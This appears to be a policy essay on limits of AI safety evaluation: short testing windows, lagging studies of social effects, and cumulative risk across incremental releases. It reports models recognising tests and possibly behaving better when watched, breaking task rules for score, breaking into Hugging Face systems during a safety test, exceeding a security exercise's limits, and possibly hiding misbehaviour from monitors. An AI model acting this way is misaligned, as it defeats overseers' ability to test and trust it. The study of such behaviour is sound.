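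Charnock and colleagues rely on informed judgement, based on company reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not compare what evaluators found in a week with what others found in a month, so readers cannot tell from their paper how many more faults a longer test would catch. They also assume that the number of staff stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. A team of twenty with a week might achieve more than a team of three with a month, although some work, such as finding out why a test failed and running it again, has to happen in order.

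The EU's code of practice also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more. METR had about 20 business days with GPT-5 if its access lasted until the launch. OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 were only 22 to 27 days apart, so an evaluator that spent those four weeks on each model would often have to start on one before finishing the last. It could do this with more staff, but it would need many more if it also tested models from Anthropic and Google.

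### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. In its first tests, Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often stated that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. In a summary that Apollo helped write, Anthropic states that the tests should not count as evidence for or against the model.

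The UK institute published findings on the same model after three working days. In its tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for the two earlier models. Apollo used different scenarios, which may explain why its results seem to show the opposite. The institute also found that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognising tests when asked to. When shown two conversations, it picked out the simulated one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it may be able to recognise a test even when it doesn't mention one.

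Apollo had the same difficulty seven months later with GPT-6 Astra. This time it published results, but Astra's outputs mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo said that, given this awareness and the limited window, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. Its data-falsification test included thousands of runs, enough to detect rare behaviour, but more runs of a test that the model recognises cannot show how it behaves when it does not recognise that it is being tested.

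Extra days would have helped Apollo only if it had used them to build more convincing tests. Evaluators can do some of this work between releases, but they need access to a new model to find out which scenarios it will recognize as tests.

### Limits other than time

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days for testing when they once had weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They also said that access was slow and that several groups often shared one capped connection to a model, so they reached the limit before finishing a large test.

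Suppose an evaluator wants to run 200 tasks five times each, and each run takes eight hours. The work takes 400 hours, or almost 17 days, if the developer allows 20 runs at once, and 40 hours if it allows 200. Long runs are now common because evaluators want to know whether a model can work alone for a day or more. In one of OpenAI's own security tests, Astra worked for 29 hours before it first succeeded, and a harder version then took another 12.

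Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder security benchmark based on software flaws that nobody had published. Buying the details of a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Older benchmarks are cheaper, but many models now score so highly on them that it is hard to tell from the results which model is more dangerous.

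Some results stay unclear however long the test lasts. METR tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the time a person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. In some runs, the model broke the rules of the task. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

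METR still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied. With more time, METR could have rewritten the tasks so that breaking the rules no longer raised the model's score, but repeating the old tasks would have left the same question about how to count attempts that broke the rules.

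OpenAI's Astra scored 63% on a biology test if its refusals to answer counted as wrong, and 90% if they counted as right. Experts score 80%, so whether the model looked better or worse than an expert depended on the scoring method. OpenAI took the cautious view and applied its stricter biological safeguards.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that demands another week of testing risks having no access next time. Chan sees short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks as consequences of this dependence.

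The same dependence affects what evaluators can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Would longer windows help?

OpenAI's argument that automation makes up for shorter tests is stronger now than it was in 2025. For the Astra release, the company replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and used software to flag serious misbehaviour. The software flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. People could not have read that many transcripts in a few weeks. Automated attackers also searched for ways around Astra's safeguards.

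But automation mostly speeds up existing tests, and it can repeat their mistakes. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its published scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the tests wrongly. Astra also showed signs of recognising the replayed tasks as tests in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded the cases where either model showed these signs.

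The UK institute's work on Astra shows why people still need time to think about a result. After recent incidents in which models had attacked real software projects, the institute built a new simulation to test whether Astra would go beyond the limits of a security exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this had affected its behavior. The institute was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card. It had also been unable to finish testing how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps.

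Another objection to long windows is that the model changes during testing. Charnock and colleagues accept that after 20 business days the tested version may be too different from the released one. These changes don't always affect the findings. The UK institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

Short windows also have this weakness. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI changed them and said its own tests showed the final version blocked all the serious attacks it had verified. Transformer reports that the institute could not properly check this claim. A developer could avoid much of the problem by giving evaluators several weeks with an early checkpoint, then a few days with the final version to repeat the most important tests. SecureBio saw two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, but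 within a single eight-day window.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, thinks release is the wrong deadline for testing because a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test, according to Axios. More time before public release would not have prevented that. According to METR, testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule out that a model has learned to hide misbehaviour from monitoring systems, and they do not get that access in an ordinary evaluation before release.

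OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, a check for unwanted behaviour, before employees could use it. The company also restricted internal use at first and monitored it.

Hobbhahn's argument is convincing for harm that a model causes by its own actions. It applies less to fraud or to people trusting bad advice, because these grow with the number of users, and a test before public release can still catch some of their causes. Starting outside tests before internal use would also cost a developer less than postponing a launch, because it would slow the company's engineers but lose no sales. Evaluators could have several weeks with the model without moving the release date, though they would still need a few days at the end to repeat their main tests on the version that customers get.

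## Why effects that take years go unmeasured

In the days or weeks before a release, evaluators mostly look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Developers also publish a little information about how their models might affect society, but it leaves out the effects that take longest to appear.

### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers had published with a new model and 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly papers and public rankings by outsiders. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on its reporting of seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A score of 0 meant the source reported nothing on the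 topic, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant results with little explanation of the method, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the result.

Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders 2.64. Reports that companies published at release averaged 0.56, about halfway between no mention and a vague mention.

The gap is partly a result of how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside papers on each topic, so the papers they found covered a topic such as bias or privacy in some depth. They included developers' reports because a model had been released, and scored each report 0 on every topic it left out. The scores are therefore weak evidence that outsiders do better research, but good evidence that someone who reads only the developer's report will learn very little about these topics.

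Reporting has also become less detailed. The table shows developers' average scores for models released in the third quarter of each year.

| Third quarter of | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Reporting on environmental impact almost disappeared. The score for bias reporting was still only 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but recovered in the third, so the decline may not last. Some quarters had few models, and the mix of developers changed, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

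None of this covers long-term effects. The researchers excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, inequality and work, because these depend on how people use a model and a developer can't measure them from the model alone. A developer could score 3 on every topic without studying whether its users lose skills.

The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One person at a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another interviewee said that companies focus on toxic content because it can damage their reputation. A third said that companies report nothing about the environment because it had become a touchy subject. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they fit the scores, which show that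 developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic. A company that thinks this way would have little reason to pay for a study of its users lasting several years unless a regulator demanded it.

### The evidence lag

Suppose researchers want to know whether using a new model makes junior programmers worse at understanding code. They need three months to recruit people and measure their skills, twelve months to follow them, and six months to analyse and publish the results. If they start on the day the model is released, they will have an answer after 21 months.

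A developer that replaces its model every ten weeks will have released nine successors by the end of the study: one before the first programmer starts, five during the follow-up and three during the analysis. The table shows how this number changes with the length of the study.

| Study | Preparation, follow-up and analysis | Total | Successors by publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month trial | 3 + 1 + 6 months | 10 months | 4 |
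| One-year study | 3 + 12 + 6 months | 21 months | 9 |
| One-year study, prepared before release and analysed quickly | 0 + 12 + 1 months | 13 months | 5 |
| Three-year study | 3 + 36 + 6 months | 45 months | 19 |

More money and better organisation can shorten the preparation and the analysis but not the follow-up, because nobody can observe an effect in a month if it takes a year to develop. Even if the researchers had everything ready on release day and published as soon as the follow-up ended, five newer models would be out.

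OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of chatbot use that was close to the first row of the table. It appeared in March 2025, ten months after the release of GPT-4o, the model participants used. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and had open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The researchers asked everyone to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

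At the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because no group went without a chatbot. People who chatted for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but participants largely chose how long to chat, so the chatbot may not have caused these differences. A bad month, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to turn to the chatbot.

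The comparison between text and voice is firmer because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. After adjusting for time spent chatting, they found that people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Those advantages shrank with heavier use.

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the trial. That is enough to compare designs, but too little to reliably predict how confiding in a chatbot every evening for three years would affect someone.

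### Two answers about doctors' skills

The Polish study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors for only a few months, but its results took years to appear. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before four centres introduced polyp-marking software with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell by six percentage points. The last examinations took place in March 2022, and the study appeared in a journal issue dated October 2025.

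The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Zhou is more concerned that the two groups of patients may have differed. Women made up 62% of the first group and 55% of the second. The larger share of men in the second group should have raised the rate, because the doctors found adenomas more often in men, but other differences may have lowered it. The study also lacked data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can affect how much they find.

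The longer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used the software. After the researchers took the software away, it was 36.3%, not significantly different from the starting rate. Among six experienced doctors, it stayed between 27% and 28% throughout. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

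A longer study has its own weaknesses. On average, the less experienced doctors did their final examinations about two years after their first, and what they learned from practice in between could have hidden a loss of skill caused by the software. Three of them did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues (2026), in which doctors' detection rates without AI also held steady after the software arrived.

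Both studies are consistent with a loss that fades once the tool is removed. Even a temporary loss would matter to patients whose doctors sometimes work without the tool.

Neither study measured whether more patients developed cancer. Most research on these tools measures only what doctors find during the examination, because cancers and deaths take years to occur. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 36.7% to 44.7%. Even so, in 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on using the software, because the evidence on cancer cases and deaths was so uncertain. Finding more polyps is not always good for patients. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* describes the possibility that doctors will mostly find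 more tiny polyps, leading to overdiagnosis and more follow-up examinations. The 44 trials were too short to settle whether the extra findings help patients, and more trials of the same length probably wouldn't settle it either.

### Young workers' jobs

Payroll records avoid much of the delay because employers already produce them every month. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published findings in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that ran to the end of June. They used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, several prominent studies combine employment records with a measure of AI exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI can do or how much people use AI for it.

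Brynjolfsson and his co-authors divided occupations into five groups by how exposed they are to AI. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

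The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. Jobs more and less exposed to AI were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. It also shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, which could mean that something else has hurt recent graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of work graduates do. In support of a link to AI, the gap remained when they left out technology companies and computer jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates had peaked. Iscenko and Millet (2026) looked at an earlier version of the findings and argued that it was a mistake to blame AI.

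*Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in hiring. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations where AI can easily do or assist with the work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts ended too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in number of employees. When hiring and departures fall by the same amount, a firm stays the same size even though people outside it have fewer chances of a job.

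Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for falling youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026), which suggests a generally weak job market.

Despite their different headlines, the American and French findings both show weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs and no visible fall in total employment. The Canadian finding is harder to reconcile with them, although AI's effect could differ between countries. In June 2026, the French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* that researchers could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because too little time had passed and partly because companies'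 use of AI was still modest. The Stanford researchers had figures within two months of the last payroll date, but more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, they still could not tell how much of the gap AI had caused.

### Obstacles that waiting does not remove

To measure an effect of AI, researchers need to know what would have happened without it, usually by observing similar people or firms that don't use it. Such people and firms are becoming hard to find. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. Almost half of the people in the chatbot trial already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week. If the researchers had told a group to avoid chatbots for a month, they would have been studying the effects of giving up chatbots.

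Firms that don't use AI are not a fair comparison for those that do, because companies choose whether to adopt it and the ones that do may already have been growing faster. A firm may report that it doesn't use AI while its employees use it on their phones. Some managers may stop hiring before they have bought any AI because they expect it to do the work later. If a company with AI takes customers from one without it, jobs may disappear at the second company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite problems of this kind as reasons why comparing adopters with other firms has not settled the question. Comparing occupations avoids some of these problems, but software developers and cooks differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

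Researchers therefore have limited time to measure a system's effects. At first, too few people use it for its effects to show up in the data, and later too few non-users are left for comparison. This is one practical form of Collingridge's dilemma. Data from before adoption become more useful as non-users disappear, but someone has to collect them in time. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose that organisations decide which effects matter to them, and how to observe them, while they are still planning to adopt a system. In their example, a railway company wants AI to help it choose job applicants and asks, among other things, whether employees will rely on the tool too much and lose critical skills. The paper has no data showing that the method works, but a company that first asks this question three years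 after adoption will have no record of what its staff could do before.

The system also changes during the study. Researchers could keep everyone on one model to avoid mixing the effects of several, but that model would become outdated, and many participants would probably use a newer one in their free time. Studies of employment have a similar problem with their measures of exposure. The main ratings in the Stanford paper come from estimates, made when GPT-4 was new, of which tasks a language model could speed up. Models can now do much more, so some occupations in the less exposed groups may no longer belong there. If so, AI has affected the comparison group too, to some extent, and the study could understate AI's effects. However, the researchers found a similar pattern with other measures of exposure.

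Developers hold much of the information about who uses their models and for what. Reuel and colleagues note that developers rarely report it for closed models, which outsiders can't download. The chatbot trial could measure how long people chatted and classify more than 300,000 messages because OpenAI took part, but this also meant that the company helped to study its own product. Four of the trial's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

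The Stanford team also relied on a developer for data. One of its most important findings is that young people's employment fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. To tell these jobs apart, the researchers used Anthropic's published index of what people ask Claude to do. The edition behind their main results covers only Anthropic's consumer apps and leaves out companies that build Claude into their own software, where AI might be more likely to replace a task entirely. The researchers included this use when they repeated the analysis with later editions, but they still relied on what Anthropic chose to publish about its customers.

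### A long trial that finished

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows that a long assessment of AI can succeed. About 106,000 women joined between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned them to normal screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software estimated each woman's risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

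Gommers and colleagues published the main results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. These are often cancers that the screening missed. Chance could explain the 12% difference, but the trial was meant to check that AI did not make screening worse, and it met that aim.

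The trial needed so many women because such cancers are rare. A study of 1,000 women in each group would have found one or two cases per group. Following the women for longer would not have made up for having too few, so researchers who study rare harms need both time and very large numbers of participants.

Several conditions made this possible. Sweden already invited women to regular screening and recorded their cancers, so the researchers could follow 106,000 people without building a new system or asking the software company who had used its product. They also started before AI had become a normal part of screening. Standard screening still used two radiologists, so the comparison group received ordinary, good care. The software did one job, and the researchers used one version of it throughout.

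The hospitals also benefited long before the trial ended. Interim results showed a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the full trial. Such a cut gives a busy hospital a good reason to keep taking part in a study whose main result is still years away.

Researchers could copy part of this design to study chatbots in schools. An education authority could choose at random which schools receive a chatbot first, then compare the exam results it already collects. It would be much harder to stop pupils in the other schools from using a chatbot at home. The authority would also have to choose what to measure, because a chatbot can affect writing, friendships, sleep and cheating, while the Swedish researchers could concentrate on cancer. Even the Swedish results, which concern patients, don't show whether years of working with AI change how well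 radiologists read mammograms without it.

### Whether findings carry over to newer models

The Swedish results appeared almost five years after the first women joined, and companies have improved their software since then. A hospital that buys a newer version has to assume that the findings still apply.

Some findings will probably last. People may stop practising a skill whenever a tool is usually right, whichever company made it. The employment gap that the Stanford researchers first described in August 2025 kept growing as developers released new models, so the early figures were a good guide to its direction but not to its size.

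Everyone in the chatbot trial used GPT-4o, but the researchers gave the two voice versions different instructions about how to behave. Among people who chatted for longer, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. The chatbot also ignored users' boundaries in about 3% of its text messages and 14% of its expressive-voice messages, a difference that could matter over time. If changing the voice and instructions can make these differences within one model, a new model could easily change the results more.

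How well a finding about one AI model applies to later models probably depends on what caused the effect. If people lose a skill because they stop practicing it, the loss should be similar with any reliable tool. Emotional dependence may come from a model's particular way of talking, which a developer can change quickly, so findings about it may not apply to the next version.

Researchers can check some of this without repeating the whole study. They can run new screening software on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they know, and count the cancers it would have marked. This takes days instead of years, but it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to the marks. Old chatbot conversations are much less useful, because a new model would have given a different first answer and nobody knows what the person would have written next. Researchers would need to give the old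 and new models to new groups of people for a few weeks and compare early signs, such as how often users accept wrong advice. They can do that only while the old model is available.

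## How small releases add up to large changes

A review that compares each new model only with the one before it can miss a large change that happens in small steps. An incremental release is one that a developer presents, or a reviewer treats, as a small improvement on an earlier model. A cumulative effect is the combined effect of many such releases, or of many people's use of them. Economists and environmental regulators dealt with this problem long before AI developers did.

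### The tyranny of small decisions

The economist Alfred Kahn gave the problem its best-known name in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". One of his examples was the passenger railway in Ithaca, New York, which ran in all weather. Many travellers took the bus, the plane or their own cars in good conditions, and used the train when those failed. No single trip by other means endangered the railway, so travellers had no reason to think about its survival, but together these trips left it with too little revenue and it stopped carrying passengers.

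Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces a passage in which Kahn imagines a hundred consumers who each choose some option *x*. The market responds with one large change equal to 100*x*, although the same people might have voted against that change if asked. Kahn's point was that each choice makes sense on its own, but the consumers never get to decide on the combined change.

A service can also disappear because people really prefer the alternative. Kahn's test was to ask how much travellers would have pledged each year to keep the trains. If the total was more than they spent on tickets, the market had failed them.

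Suppose a law firm gives its trainees' research work to a chatbot and hires fewer trainees. It can still recruit experienced lawyers later if other firms keep training them. If most firms do the same, there will be fewer experienced lawyers to recruit in ten years, unless the profession finds another way to train them. No firm would have chosen this outcome, and even a firm that assessed the chatbot carefully for its own purposes would have had no reason to look into it.

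### How environmental review counts small changes

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, wrote rules for these studies. The council's *Terminology and Index* (2010) defines a cumulative impact as the effect of one action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever takes them. Under this definition, an agency reviewing the tenth housing development beside a lake had to take account of the first nine and any eleventh already planned. The rules also barred anyone from making a project count as insignificant by "breaking it down into small component parts".

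This ban on splitting was at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network, et al v. FERC* (2014), which concerned Tennessee Gas's pipeline in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The company laid wider pipe along the eastern part of the line in four projects of about 130, 7, 40 and 8 miles. The federal energy regulator reviewed each project separately. It did not consider the other three when it found that the 40-mile project would have no significant impact. Environmental groups claimed that this project alone had cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

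The regulator argued that each project stood alone because it served different customers under different contracts. The judges ruled that the regulator should have considered the projects together because they overlapped in time and all the gas passed through all the new sections. The court sent the case back in June 2014, after the company had built all four projects between 2010 and 2013.

AI developers would probably pass the test that the pipeline failed, which was whether each section had substantial use apart from the others. A few miles of wide pipe have little use on their own, but a chatbot works well without its successor. The definition of cumulative impact fits AI better because it covers the combined effect of actions that have nothing in common except what they affect, including the actions of competitors. However, while regulators can add up affected forest in acres, nobody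 has an equally good unit for adding up the effects of successive models on how students learn.

The definition did not solve the problem even for forests and rivers. A handbook published by the Clinton White House attributes much of the unwanted environmental change that continued after the law took effect to incremental effects, and notes that past studies had focused mainly on single projects. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it comes from the agency that wrote the rules.

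The council revoked these rules in February 2025 and made the decision final in January 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. The Interior Department dropped its own requirement for cumulative analysis in February 2026, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) gives the aim as faster and simpler permits. Cumulative review does take longer, because it has to cover a project together with everything around it, and opponents can always name one more thing that the study left out.

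### A baseline that moves

Suppose each new model scores 15% higher than the previous one on some measure of risk, and the developer's rules require a full review only when the increase is at least 50%. No release reaches that threshold, so no review takes place. After ten releases, the score is about four times its starting level (1.15¹⁰). At one release every ten weeks, this takes less than two years.

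Now suppose the rules compare each model with the last one that had a full review. The third release reaches 1.15³, or about 1.52, times the starting level, which is enough to trigger a review.

| Release | Level (start = 1) | Rise over previous model | Rise over last fully reviewed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 1.32 | 15% | 32% |
| 3 | 1.52 | 15% | 52%: review |
| 4 | 1.75 | 15% | 15% |
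| 6 | 2.31 | 15% | 52%: review |
| 9 | 3.52 | 15% | 52%: review |
| 10 | 4.05 | 15% | 15% |

In general, if each release adds a fraction *g* and the threshold is a fraction *θ*, the review happens at the first release *n* where (1 + *g*)ⁿ is at least 1 + *θ*. If each release added 5% instead of 15%, the review would happen at the ninth release. Under the first rule, no review would happen as long as *g* stayed below *θ*.

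The better baseline, the last approved model, only ensures that someone reviews the change. If reviewers ask whether a 52% rise since that model is acceptable, they may approve it three times, and the measure will still quadruple. To prevent that, they also need a fixed reference point, such as the original model or a maximum level of risk.

Real risk may not grow this steadily, and a new model can be safer than the last. For example, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour less than half as often as the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

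### What triggers a full evaluation

For a time, Anthropic used the better baseline, which is the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required another such assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than that one, meaning that its effective compute had grown at least fourfold or that six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains in the efficiency of the methods. A model below both limits needed no further testing, although the official in charge of the policy could still order an assessment.

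The six-month limit probably mattered more than the compute limit. Anthropic's later policy uses ninefold growth in a year as an example of a normal pace. At that pace, effective compute takes about seven and a half months to grow fourfold, so the six-month limit would be reached first. A time limit also has the advantage that nobody can argue about whether it has passed.

The limit was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) says that it once finished its evaluations three days late and that the extra days improved them. It extended the limit to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. This is a reasonable trade, but with a release every two months, three releases can fall within that limit.

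Under the newer rules, regular reviews are no longer tied to releases. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, though the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

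The baseline for this second rule can move, because an earlier analysis counts even if it appeared in a model's system card. If each system card covers the relevant risks, each model joins the baseline on release, and a series of modest improvements might never require a separate analysis. The regular Risk Report makes up for much of this, because it has to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, regardless of how much the latest model improved. But it covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic leaves other effects on society to its usage rules and research.

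In one case, when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeds Opus 4.5's abilities. Because this baseline is fixed, a long series of small improvements would still require a report, as long as someone is willing to say when "clearly" applies.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind began with triggers based on compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The three companies chose twofold, fourfold and sixfold growth for much the same purpose, which suggests that none had strong evidence for its number.

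OpenAI later tied its evaluations to releases, promising in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* compares models with levels of ability called High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at Critical this requirement starts during development. The levels stay fixed when a new model comes out, so ten small steps towards one of them count as much as a single large step. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version.

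### Judging a model by the risk it adds

Under some rules, developers compare a model with what competitors already offer. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis in its policy. The company explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic attaches conditions to this argument. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a report that compares its models and safeguards with its competitors', explains the benefits of continuing, and describes what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the company's independent trust must approve the report. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the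 reports as a way for the company to signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high, even if the company itself proceeds.

Under a related clause in OpenAI's framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

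When there are several developers, clauses that let a company compare a new model's risk with that of its rivals' models can let the baseline move, even when each company keeps careful records of its own models. Suppose three companies take turns releasing models, and each new model is 15% riskier than the riskiest one already available. Each company's new model is then 52% riskier than its previous one. That increase would be enough to require a new review if the company compared the model with the last one it reviewed, but the increase over its rivals' models is only 15%. After ten releases, the risk across the industry has roughly quadrupled, even though every company can truthfully say that it added little.

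The reasoning behind the clauses is still sound for some harms. If a criminal can already get attack instructions from one model, a second model that gives the same instructions adds little danger. But the reasoning is much less convincing where harm grows with the number of users or systems in use. A second persuasive chatbot may attract people who never used the first, and a third automated recruitment tool may reach employers that the first two did not.

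### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a small step

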